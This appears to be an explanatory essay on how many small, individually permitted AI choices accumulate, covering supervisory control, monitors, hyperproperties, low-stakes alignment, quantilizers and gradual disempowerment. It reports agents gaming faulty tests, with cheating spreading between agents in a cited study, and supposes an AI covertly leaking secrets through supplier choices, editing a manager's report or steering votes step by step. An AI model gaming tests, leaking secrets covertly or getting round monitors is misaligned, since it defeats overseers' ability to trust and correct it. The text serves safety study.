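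Agents that work well alone can also get stuck when they work together. Schmidt, Moor and Perk (2008), in *Nonblocking Hierarchical Control of Decentralized Discrete Event Systems*, trace such conflicts to disagreement over shared events. For example, a purchasing AI might wait for a deposit before ordering, while a payments AI waits for the order before releasing the deposit. Neither has broken a rule, but the order is never placed. Checking for these conflicts takes a lot of computation because each added component multiplies the number of combined states. Ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million.

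The supervisor also has to see what happens. Suppose staff can order a part by phone, the AI can order the same part online, and the firm wants at most one order. The firm can ban phone orders in advance but can't see them when they happen, so if it allows both kinds, it can't tell when to stop the AI. It could ban either kind, but each ban allows orders that the other forbids, so no single rule is the least restrictive. Wonham and colleagues note that this difficulty is general when some events are hidden, and that building a supervisor then becomes too slow for many practical systems.

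Engineers can apply the same approach to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Researchers call the supervisor in this setting a *shield* and compute it from the rule and a model of the AI's surroundings. The shield either gives the AI a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe action after the AI proposes it. As with Simplex, the guarantee depends on the model and not on what the AI has learned, so the AI can keep learning. If the model assumes that suppliers always confirm orders, the guarantee no longer holds if a supplier fails to confirm one.

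### A manager and an operator

The manager of the purchasing firm reads a monthly report and does not see each event. In 1990, Zhong and Wonham extended the theory to this kind of arrangement. Ngo and Seow, in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Real-Time Supervisory Control*, describe it as a manager who issues commands to an operator, who controls the real system. The manager works from a simplified model, in which each real event either adds one entry to the manager's record or leaves it unchanged. Dozens of emails, quotes and stock checks might therefore appear only as "payment made". When the manager forbids such an entry, the operator must work out which real events to disable so that it never occurs.

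A coarse rule can fail when one entry in the manager's model covers two situations that need different handling. Suppose "payment made" covers both payments that the AI releases and payments that a supplier collects by direct debit. The operator can prevent the AI's payments but not the direct debits. If the manager orders a freeze on payments, money may still leave the account, and the manager's model doesn't show that this can happen.

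The remedy is to split the entry in two, "payment released" and "payment collected". Ngo and Seow, in *Command and Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, state the general condition, *output-control consistency*, which requires that for each kind of entry, the real events since the previous entry either always include at least one controllable event or never do. The manager can then treat each kind of entry as controllable or uncontrollable without exceptions.

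Even then, the operator may have to prevent more than the manager asked. *Hierarchical Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zamani Fekri and Hashtrudi-Zad) gives an example with three reported events, A, B and C. All three begin with the same real step, which the operator can disable. After that step, the operator can still prevent A or B, but not C. If the manager forbids only C, the operator has to disable the shared step, which prevents A and B too. In the firm, the shared step could be ordering from a supplier, and C could be a late delivery. To rule out late deliveries, the operator would have to stop ordering from that supplier, which would also rule out punctual ones.

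*Hierarchical consistency* means that the manager gets exactly what the manager ordered. If θ is the map from real sequences to the manager's record, K_high is the set of records the manager allows, and K_low is the set of real sequences that occur under the operator's control, then

θ(K_low) = K_high.

Output-control consistency and one further condition together ensure this. The further condition rules out pairs of reported events like A and C, which share a controllable step after which the operator cannot prevent one of them.

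Designers can often meet these conditions by adding detail to the manager's model, but Wonham and colleagues warn that this model can become larger than the model of the real system. The manager would then lose the main benefit of delegating. Ngo and Seow also point out that if the high-level model does not represent time accurately, designers often have to examine the levels below it to check that the real system will meet its deadlines.

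Checking consistency is easy when the manager and operator can observe every event. Masopust (2026), in *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems*, studied one of the conditions needed when they cannot. The condition applies when two real histories look identical to an observer and the manager's model allows the same controllable event after each. The real system must then be able to reach that event from both histories, through intermediate steps that also look identical. Masopust proved that a computer can check this in polynomial time if each event leads to only one possible next state. If an event can have several outcomes, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

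Hierarchical consistency also covers only what the manager's model includes. If no entry in the model distinguishes a reliable supplier from an unreliable one, the manager cannot give an order about reliability.

### What survives when an AI fills in the details

Refinement theory is the study of what remains true after someone settles the options that a specification leaves open. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) treat a system as the set T of its possible runs, where each run is a sequence of states. They treat a property of single runs as the set P of all runs that have it. The system satisfies the property if T ⊆ P.

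When an AI settles an open choice, it rules out some runs and leaves a smaller set T′. Since T′ ⊆ T and T ⊆ P, it follows that T′ ⊆ P. So an AI that stays within the specification cannot break a property of single runs that the specification already guarantees, whatever its reasons for choosing.

This covers many useful rules. Clarkson and Schneider's examples include never writing to the network after reading a file, performing only the operations a user has the right to request, and eventually answering every request. In the purchasing firm, it covers "every order goes to A or B" and "no order exceeds $100". If one run is a whole year of orders, it also covers the $1 million budget, provided the specification enforces the limit.

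Other properties belong to the set of runs as a whole, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider call these *hyperproperties*. Inspecting each run separately is not enough to tell whether a system has one.

Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* gives an example about secrecy. A program has a hidden variable h and a visible variable v, which both take values from a set T. The specification is "choose v from T", so an observer who sees v learns nothing about h. But "set v to h" is a valid refinement, because h is always in T. That refinement reveals h to anyone who sees v. Computer scientists call this the *refinement paradox*.

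The same thing can happen with two suppliers. Suppose the firm is secretly considering a takeover offer, and the AI can read the relevant emails. The rule is "buy from A or B", and the AI buys from A if the firm plans to refuse the offer and from B if the firm plans to accept. Every order goes to an approved supplier at an approved price, but anyone who knows the pattern can learn the firm's plans by watching the deliveries.

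The stakes of such an order could be millions of dollars, not the $10 that a manager would estimate from price, quality and delay.

Averages can change too. Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on average response time is a property of single runs if the average is taken within each run, but not if it is taken over all runs. Suppose A delivers in two days, B delivers in four, and the rule requires every order to arrive within five. The manager expects a roughly even split, with an average of three days. An AI that always picks B obeys the rule on every order but raises the average to four days.

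As with secrecy, an AI can follow a coarse rule and still violate equal treatment. The rule "buy from A or B" allows either supplier, regardless of which one the purchasing page lists first. If the AI always picks the first one listed, it follows the rule, but the position on the page now decides who wins the order. A single purchase can't reveal this bias, so Allouah and colleagues had to compare many choices to find it in AI shoppers.

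### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A simple way to enforce a rule on a program is to watch it run and halt it before it breaks the rule. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that this works only for *safety properties*. These are rules that a run of the program breaks at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

The monitor must base its decision on what has happened so far in a single run. It can enforce "never write to the network after reading a file" by halting the program just before it writes. But it cannot enforce "eventually answer every request", because a pending request might still be answered later, and halting the program would prevent that.

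A monitor cannot enforce secrecy by checking orders, because an order to B looks the same whether the AI chose B for its price or to signal that a takeover is coming. To tell the difference, the monitor would need to know what the AI would have done if the firm had planned to refuse the takeover offer. The monitor could prevent the leak by allowing orders only to A, but then the AI would have no choice to make.

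Even some safety properties cannot be enforced in practice. Halting a program does not stop a supplier from collecting a direct debit, just as Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor cannot stop a machine from breaking down. A monitor that can also act, as Simplex does through its backup controller, can do more than one that can only halt.

### Protecting properties of the whole set

Morgan resolves the paradox with a stricter definition of refinement. The definition tracks the *shadow* of h, the set of values that h could still have as far as the observer knows. Setting v to 0 leaves the shadow unchanged. If h is a number from 0 to 3 and the program sets v to 0 when h is even and 1 when it is odd, the shadow shrinks to two values. Setting v to h shrinks it to one. A refinement is valid only if it leaves the observer at least as ignorant as the specification did, so "choose v from T" no longer permits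 "set v to h". Overwriting v afterwards does not restore the shadow, because the observer may remember the earlier value.

The stricter definition still permits every ordinary refinement that does not involve the hidden variable. To show that it leaves programmers enough freedom, Morgan used it to derive the Dining Cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing who.

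In practice, the firm should keep the takeover emails away from the AI that chooses suppliers. In one of Morgan's examples, whatever chooses the visible value v cannot see the hidden value h, so even if the two happen to match, an observer can't know that they do. The firm also needs to be careful about what its logs reveal. Suppose h is 0 or 1, and a program sets v either to h or to its opposite. Observers who see only v learn nothing about h, but they can work it out if a log also shows which instruction ran.

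Another approach is to choose a property that survives refinement, as Clarkson and Schneider prove that all "safety hyperproperties" do. One of these is *observational determinism*, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot break this, because every pair that remains was already in the original set. It can break the weaker kind of secrecy in Morgan's example, which requires that certain other runs exist, such as one in which the AI buys from B even though the firm plans to refuse the offer. An AI can destroy that secrecy by never making the choices that produce those runs.

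The rule "buy from A or B" does not satisfy observational determinism, since two identical situations could lead to different suppliers. The firm would need a tighter rule, such as "use A for odd-numbered orders and B for even ones". An observer could then learn nothing about the takeover from the orders, as long as their number and timing do not depend on it. But this rule also settles every choice of supplier in advance, so the firm no longer needs an AI to make them.

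A firm can also check sets of runs directly. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) use *self-composition*, which treats several runs of a system as a single run of several copies side by side, then checks an ordinary property of the combination. To test for position bias, for example, an engineer could give two copies of a purchasing program the same orders, swap the suppliers' positions in one, and look for any order on which the copies choose different suppliers. The method works with TLA+, a language whose tools companies had already used for two decades to check designs. It handles a broad class of rules, including the published secrecy conditions that compare a fixed number of runs.

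The method needs a precise description of how the system chooses, and its proponents consider it most useful for high-level designs, not finished code. Nobody has such a description for a large language model that picks suppliers. The firm can still run paired tests, as Allouah and colleagues did, but these cover only the situations someone thought to try. An AI that deliberately leaks a secret might also use a signal the testers did not look for.

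Comparing a fixed number of runs also cannot settle an average over all runs. If two orders each take four days, the overall average could still be three days or four. To find out which, the firm has to keep records of many orders and average their times.

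## How bounded choices add up

An average or a total can shift even though every order obeys the rules. Suppose suppliers A and B both charge $100 and the firm's AI places 10,000 orders in a year.

| How the AI chooses | Typical gap between the suppliers' yearly sales |
|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin for each order | $10,000 |
| Picks A on 55% of orders | $100,000 |
| Always picks A | $1 million |

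With a fair coin, most of the orders cancel out. The $10,000 is one standard deviation, or $100 × √10,000. All three patterns stay within a $100 per-action limit and the $1 million budget.

The gap due to chance grows with the square root of the number of orders, while the gap due to a lean grows in proportion to the number itself. Over 100 orders, chance and a 55/45 lean each contribute about $1,000. Over 10,000 orders, the lean contributes ten times as much as chance.

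Errors cancel out only when gains from some can offset losses from others. If the worse of two suppliers costs the firm $10 more per order, an AI that chooses at random will pick it about 5,000 times in 10,000 orders and lose the firm about $50,000. Choosing the better supplier on the other orders doesn't recover that money.

Choices can also add up when no one can predict which direction they will favor. Suppose each order is equally likely to go to A or B, but any two orders have a correlation of r. The variance of the gap, counted in orders, is then n + n(n − 1)r. With 10,000 orders, a correlation of 0.01 raises the typical gap from $10,000 to about $100,000.

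### Why copies of one model choose alike

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produced. If one copy favours the first supplier on the page, the others do too, so a hundred purchasing agents that run on one model don't make independent choices. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The tests also included staplers, and some brands were never chosen.

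A seller who finds a weakness in one copy of the AI can exploit it in all of them. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added short marketing claims to one of two otherwise identical products. Six of the variations each won at least 95% of the AI's choices. To compare their strength, the researchers raised the product's price until the AI chose it only half the time. The increase needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o, but losses from any shared weakness add up in the same way. If supplier B found a sentence that let it charge 10% more and still win every order, the firm would overpay by $10 on each $100 order, or $100,000 a year.

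Using models from different companies has limited benefit because they often make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

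Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none.

Some of this agreement may be justified, since accurate firms should all reject an unsuitable applicant. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly cautions that two models may fail the same test questions because those questions are hard. The reason models agree matters for judging whether they are too alike, but not for adding up losses. If a misleading catalogue entry causes every model to err, the firm loses money on all the orders it affects.

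### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents' behavior can also become correlated when they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test.

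When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's code, labeled by whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and did not read the sentence.

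Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. When agents could see the warning, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

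Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat in every round and 64 to always be honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

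In teams that saw an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. If agents in the networks had cheated independently at that rate, each network would have had about one cheat per round. A 30% rate means about 57 cheats per round. Testing one agent at a time would therefore have badly underestimated the total.

The effect varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copy cheats than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Evidence that the effect persists on later tasks is mixed. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent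 took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

### Low-stakes alignment

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which an AI's many small decisions would stay safe in total. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the AI's average behaviour over a long period matters. Christiano told Filan (2021) in an interview that a reward function that captures what people care about, together with constant retraining while the AI works, would be enough to keep the AI safe in such a situation.

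The formal version uses four quantities.

- T is the number of decisions.
- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of the final outcome if the AI chooses y at step t and makes aligned choices from then on.
- ρ is the most that Uₜ can differ between two options at any step. This is the largest stakes of any one choice.
- k is the retraining delay, the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from a given one.

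The goal is for the AI's total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to be at most some constant times ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). The following argument for why this is achievable takes k = 1 for simplicity.

1. Let yₜ be the AI's choice at step t and yₜ* the aligned choice. An AI that was aligned throughout would achieve U₀(y₀*). The real AI achieves U_T(y_T).
2. Uₜ already assumes aligned choices after step t, so Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*).
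3. If we add up the losses Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all steps, the middle terms cancel and leave U₀(y₀*) − U_T(y_T). The total loss is therefore exactly the sum of the losses from the separate choices.
4. Each loss is at most ρ, so an AI that never learns loses at most about ρT. An AI that keeps learning loses less and less per choice. For stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, mathematicians have proved that the total grows only with √T if the loss function is convex (shaped like a single bowl).

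For the purchasing firm, ρ is $10 and T is 10,000. Leaving out the unknown constant gives these rough figures.

| Retraining | Delay k | ρk√T |
|---|---|---|
| After every order | 1 | $1,000 |
| Daily | 27 | $27,000 |
| Monthly | 830 | $830,000 |

With monthly retraining, the formula gives no protection, because its limit is higher than the $100,000 an AI would lose by picking the worse supplier every time. The limit falls below the loss from always picking the worse supplier only when T is larger than k², which is about 690,000 orders, or 69 years of purchasing. The $8,300 ceiling (ρ × k) is much lower because it assumes that the manager finds the fault in the first monthly report and fixes it completely, whereas Christiano's target allows for an AI that needs many rounds of correction.

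### What the low-stakes argument assumes

The argument assumes a correct objective. Nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, so the firm has to score orders some other way. If its score leaves out reliability and this leads the AI to choose a supplier that is $2 worse on each order, the firm loses $20,000 a year. More training on the same score will not reduce the loss.

Learning also has to keep up with new situations. The proof for convex functions does not cover neural networks, whose loss functions have many local minima. Christiano argued informally that a similar result should still hold. If training cannot find the best possible model, that limits both the real AI and the aligned AI it is compared with.

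Finally, AI systems must not be able to corrupt their training or seize control of resources before people can retrain them. This condition applies to all the AI systems in the world, not just the one in the purchasing department. An AI that could edit the manager's monthly report would violate the condition even if each of its orders were worth only $100.

Christiano thought low stakes alone would not make AI safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand the steps, because things could get worse a little at a time. In the interview with Filan, he compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold accountable.

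Under Christiano's definition of stakes, the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the stakes of all the choices (step 3). So if many apparently harmless choices lead to a disaster, either someone underestimated the stakes, often by counting only immediate effects, or the losses could not be added up because there was no single measure of value.

The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a test case in which a catastrophe needs 100 preconditions, each harmless alone. An AI could bring about 99 of them without loss, because an aligned AI would then stop. The hundredth choice could cause the catastrophe, so the situation was never low-stakes, although the first 99 choices did not show this.

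### Early errors lead to unfamiliar situations

*Behaviour cloning* trains an AI to do a job by copying an expert's recorded choices. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the job's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. Suppose the AI makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. After the first mistake, it never gets back on track and loses one unit at every step, including the one where it made the mistake. Its expected loss is

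Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹,

which is at most T²ε, and also at most T. If each mistake cost only one step, the loss would be Tε. For a job of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the AI loses about 4.9 steps on average instead of 0.1.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that a small mistake can put the AI in a situation that the expert's records do not cover. The AI then makes larger errors, which lead to even less familiar situations. For example, the purchasing AI might have learned from a buyer who always kept two weeks of stock. One late order leaves only three days of stock, which never happened in the records. The AI therefore orders the wrong amount, and the next week's stock position is even less like those in the records.

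If an expert could easily recover from the late order, its stakes are small, and the AI's total loss is large because the AI makes far more mistakes in unfamiliar situations than its record of 1 in 1,000 suggests. If even an expert couldn't recover, the late order was itself a high-stakes mistake.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell's bound cannot be improved for behaviour cloning in general. But the bound describes the worst case, and errors build up more slowly in many jobs. A method called DAgger lets the AI act and then asks the expert what to do in the situations the AI reached, much as Christiano's retraining uses the decisions that actually arise. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which such methods did better than cloning, though perhaps partly for other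 reasons. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, they do no better in the worst case. How fast errors build up in real AI work, such as editing and coding, has to be measured.

### Small choices that remove an option

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. The train was the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. In good weather many travellers took the bus, the plane or their car, and the railway could not cover its costs with the passengers who remained. Each traveller's choice was sensible for that day's trip and had a negligible effect on the railway's survival, but nobody asked travellers whether they wanted to keep the railway.

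Kahn suggested asking how much each person would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. He believed the pledges would have exceeded what people actually spent on fares, so the closure left them worse off by their own standards. He called this the tyranny of small decisions. The ecologist William Odum later applied the idea to the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Almost half of these marshes disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as people made hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts to other uses.

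The same thing could happen to supplier B. Suppose B needs 3,000 orders a year to stay open, and A is $1 cheaper on every order. The AI sends all 10,000 orders to A, which is the correct choice for each order considered alone, and saves the firm $10,000. B closes. With no rival left, A raises its price by $20 an order, and next year's parts cost the firm $200,000 more.

When A has received 7,000 orders, the firm can still save B by sending it all the rest. One more order to A makes B's closure certain, so about $200,000 depends on that order, even though it looks just like the one before. As with the vehicle approaching the wall, how much a choice matters depends on the state of the system.

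If the firm does not know B's threshold, the risk is spread over many orders. Suppose the firm thinks each of the 10,000 orders is equally likely to be the one that closes B. Each order to A then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200,000 loss, an expected loss of $20, which is twice the $10 that the manager counted as the stakes.

Correlation makes thresholds harder to see. If 50 firms use the same model and each provides 2% of B's income, no single firm's orders decide whether B survives. But if one update changes which supplier the model chooses, B could lose all 50 customers at once.

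### Chains of approved steps

A group sometimes approves every step and still reaches a result that none of its members wanted. Suppose three departments have budgets of $100,000 each. An AI proposes small changes, and a majority of the three department heads must approve each one. It proposes to take $3,000 from one department, give $1,000 to each of the other two and spend the last $1,000 on a consultant. Two departments gain, so the proposal passes. The AI then does the same to the second department and the third, which leaves each department with $99,000.

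After three votes, every department has $99,000. After 294 votes, every department has $2,000 and the consultant has received $294,000. No vote changed any department's budget by more than $3,000, and every vote passed by two to one.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in 1976. Suppose options vary along at least two dimensions, such as spending on parts and spending on staff, and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal. Whoever chooses the order of votes can then lead the group from any option to any other, unless some option can beat or tie every other. The theorem assumes that voters compare each proposal only with the current position, whereas department heads who looked ahead could refuse the first deal.

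Christiano's sum does not limit the damage here because it requires one measure of value for the whole process. Each vote makes things better for a different majority, and these improvements do not add up to an improvement for anyone.

A single person can have the same trouble. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who wears a device that delivers a constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never move back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step seems worth taking. At the highest settings the wearer is in so much pain that they would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

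Some philosophers reply that if a thousand steps lead to agony, the average step must add a thousandth of the difference, even if the wearer can't feel it. They conclude that the wearer underestimates how much each step matters. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

A manager who compares each monthly report with the last one is in a similar position. Suppose 2% of parts are faulty at first, and the rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a month. If each report covers 830 parts, about 17 are faulty at first, give or take four. The monthly increase adds less than half a faulty part, so the manager can't distinguish it from chance, even though the rate reaches 5% after five years.

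### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government through small steps, without any AI trying to seize power. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably willing to work and able to pay. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%.

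AI could weaken both kinds of influence one task at a time. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers, investments and staff may outcompete firms that keep people closely involved, which then have to follow or fail. Workers lose income, and with it their power as customers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from these changes can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds the changes up. As with Ithaca's travellers, each firm makes a sensible choice, but nobody chooses the overall result.

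Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. The researchers think disempowerment could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

This argument is about the future, and evidence for its early stages is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win but reflect human values poorly, important work could drift away from those values early on. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) describes a further loop, in which AI advice shapes human decisions, which then become training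 data for later AI. It also says there is too little evidence to tell how widespread such delegation is.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. Capital owners would still receive income when wages disappear, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Davidson thinks it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power. He can imagine all humans losing power even if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

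Defenders of the argument answer that property and taxes depend on a state that still serves people, and that formal power can remain after real control is lost. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Critics of this comparison point out that British kings lost their power visibly, through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

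*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a broader form of that objection. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only reinforces the danger, but Jedlička expects people to form movements, fight over AI and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. Serious opposition of this kind would make gradual disempowerment less likely, though conflict over AI could itself do great harm.

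Davidson also argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why taking work back from AI might be hard. There may be no other way to do the work as efficiently, and by the time people realise that things are going badly, AI systems may control the means of changing course. The first reason would apply to a purchasing firm that had let its human buyers go, even if its AI had no wish to keep its job.

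## How much can be steered by choosing among approved options

A bias towards one supplier adds up over many choices, even if nobody intends it. An AI that plans ahead can steer the outcome more, because it can choose each detail to produce a particular combination. The manager may have approved every option in that combination without considering them together.

### Counting selection in bits

Suppose an AI makes 20 choices, each between two approved options. It is picking one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Computer scientists measure selection in *bits*, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Twenty such choices amount to 20 bits, and a single choice among 1,000 equally likely options amounts to about 10. In general, singling out a fraction q of the possibilities takes log₂(1/q) bits.

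For example, suppose a firm buys 20 parts for a machine, and suppliers A and B each sell an approved version of every part. Each part is fine on its own, but one of the roughly one million combinations overheats. A buyer who flips a coin for each part will almost certainly never build that machine. An AI that knows the combination can build it on the first try using only approved parts.

The number of bits limits how unlikely a result the AI can bring about, but not how much the result matters. An AI that places 10,000 orders has 10,000 bits of selection, but if those orders affect only cost, it can't lose the firm more than their combined stakes of $100,000. But an AI with only one bit of selection can do great damage if it chooses whether to delete the only copy of a database.

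### Limiting how selective the AI may be

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, an AI that is only somewhat selective. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. With q = 1 it imitates the human. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like an AI that always takes the highest-ranked action.

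Suppose q is 0.1. The quantilizer discards 90% of the probability, so each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely as before. No action can gain more than that. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted process.

If one in 10,000 of a human buyer's monthly plans would leave the factory without a vital part, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a plan at most once in 1,000 months on average. It reaches that rate if all the harmful plans rank in the top tenth, perhaps because running down stocks saves money.

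Simplex needs someone to describe the harm as a set of states, but a quantilizer's guarantee covers harms nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm does better than a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* therefore recommends something like a quantilizer when people can specify a safe process but know nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative.

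The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted process is. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, people should be able to sample from that process many times without getting a bad result. If one in 50 plans by human buyers causes a disaster, up to one in five plans by a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so.

### Twenty selective steps

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the AI is selective at every step, each step can make a harmful sequence up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply. Over T steps,

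probability of any sequence ≤ (1/q)ᵀ × its probability under the trusted process.

The same factor limits the risk of a disaster. If the trusted process has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, the limits for 20 steps are as follows.

| Fraction kept at each step | Factor after 20 steps | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | 8 in a billion |
| 50% | about 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
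| 10% | 10²⁰ | no limit |

When a trusted buyer is equally likely to choose A or B, keeping the top 50% means always taking the one the AI ranks higher. The middle row therefore describes an AI that can choose freely between two options at every step.

These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. Suppose the bad combination in the machine with 20 parts causes a fire one time in 1,000. A buyer who flips coins has about a one in a million chance of choosing that combination, and so about a one in a billion chance of causing a fire. An AI that always chooses it raises the risk to one in 1,000. But if the AI picks the cheaper version of each part, and price has nothing to do with overheating, there is no reason to expect the risk to exceed one in a billion.

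The factor also stays small if each order's harm depends only on that order. With q = 1/2, the expected harm from each order can at most double, so the expected total can at most double, however many orders there are. The factor of a million applies only when the harm depends on how the choices combine.

One remedy is to select once, among whole plans. An AI that picks at random from the better half of all 20-step plans at most doubles the risk. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies the idea to a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing such a policy when the number of situations is finite. The drawback is that the AI can improve much less on what people would have done. To keep the risk from more than doubling over 10,000 separate orders, it could discard only the worst options making up 0.007% of the probability at each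 order.

### Staying close to an imitator

Nobody can write down exactly how likely a human buyer is to take each possible action, so a firm would probably train a model to imitate its buyers. Similarly, when AI developers train a language model to earn rewards, they often penalise it for drifting too far from a *base model* that has learned to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an AI can stay close to such an imitator and still behave in ways the humans never would.

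Developers usually measure the drift by *KL divergence*, which is roughly how much evidence the AI's actions give, on average, that they did not come from the base model. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A divergence of ten nats is enough for the AI to always do something the base model does once in 22,000 times.

Suppose the firm's buyers would never pay an invoice into an employee's personal account. Their records can't prove this, so a model trained on them might give such a payment a probability of one in 22,000. An AI allowed to diverge from the model by ten nats could then be certain to make the payment, if it faced the choice only once, and still be within its budget. Its divergence from the buyers themselves would be infinite, because their probability of making the payment is zero.

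More training data does not solve the problem, at least in theory. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator, roughly as follows.

1. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe how people act, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. For each of these programs there is another that acts the same way until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the AI's reward as well as it can. Suppose the change takes Δ extra bits of code.
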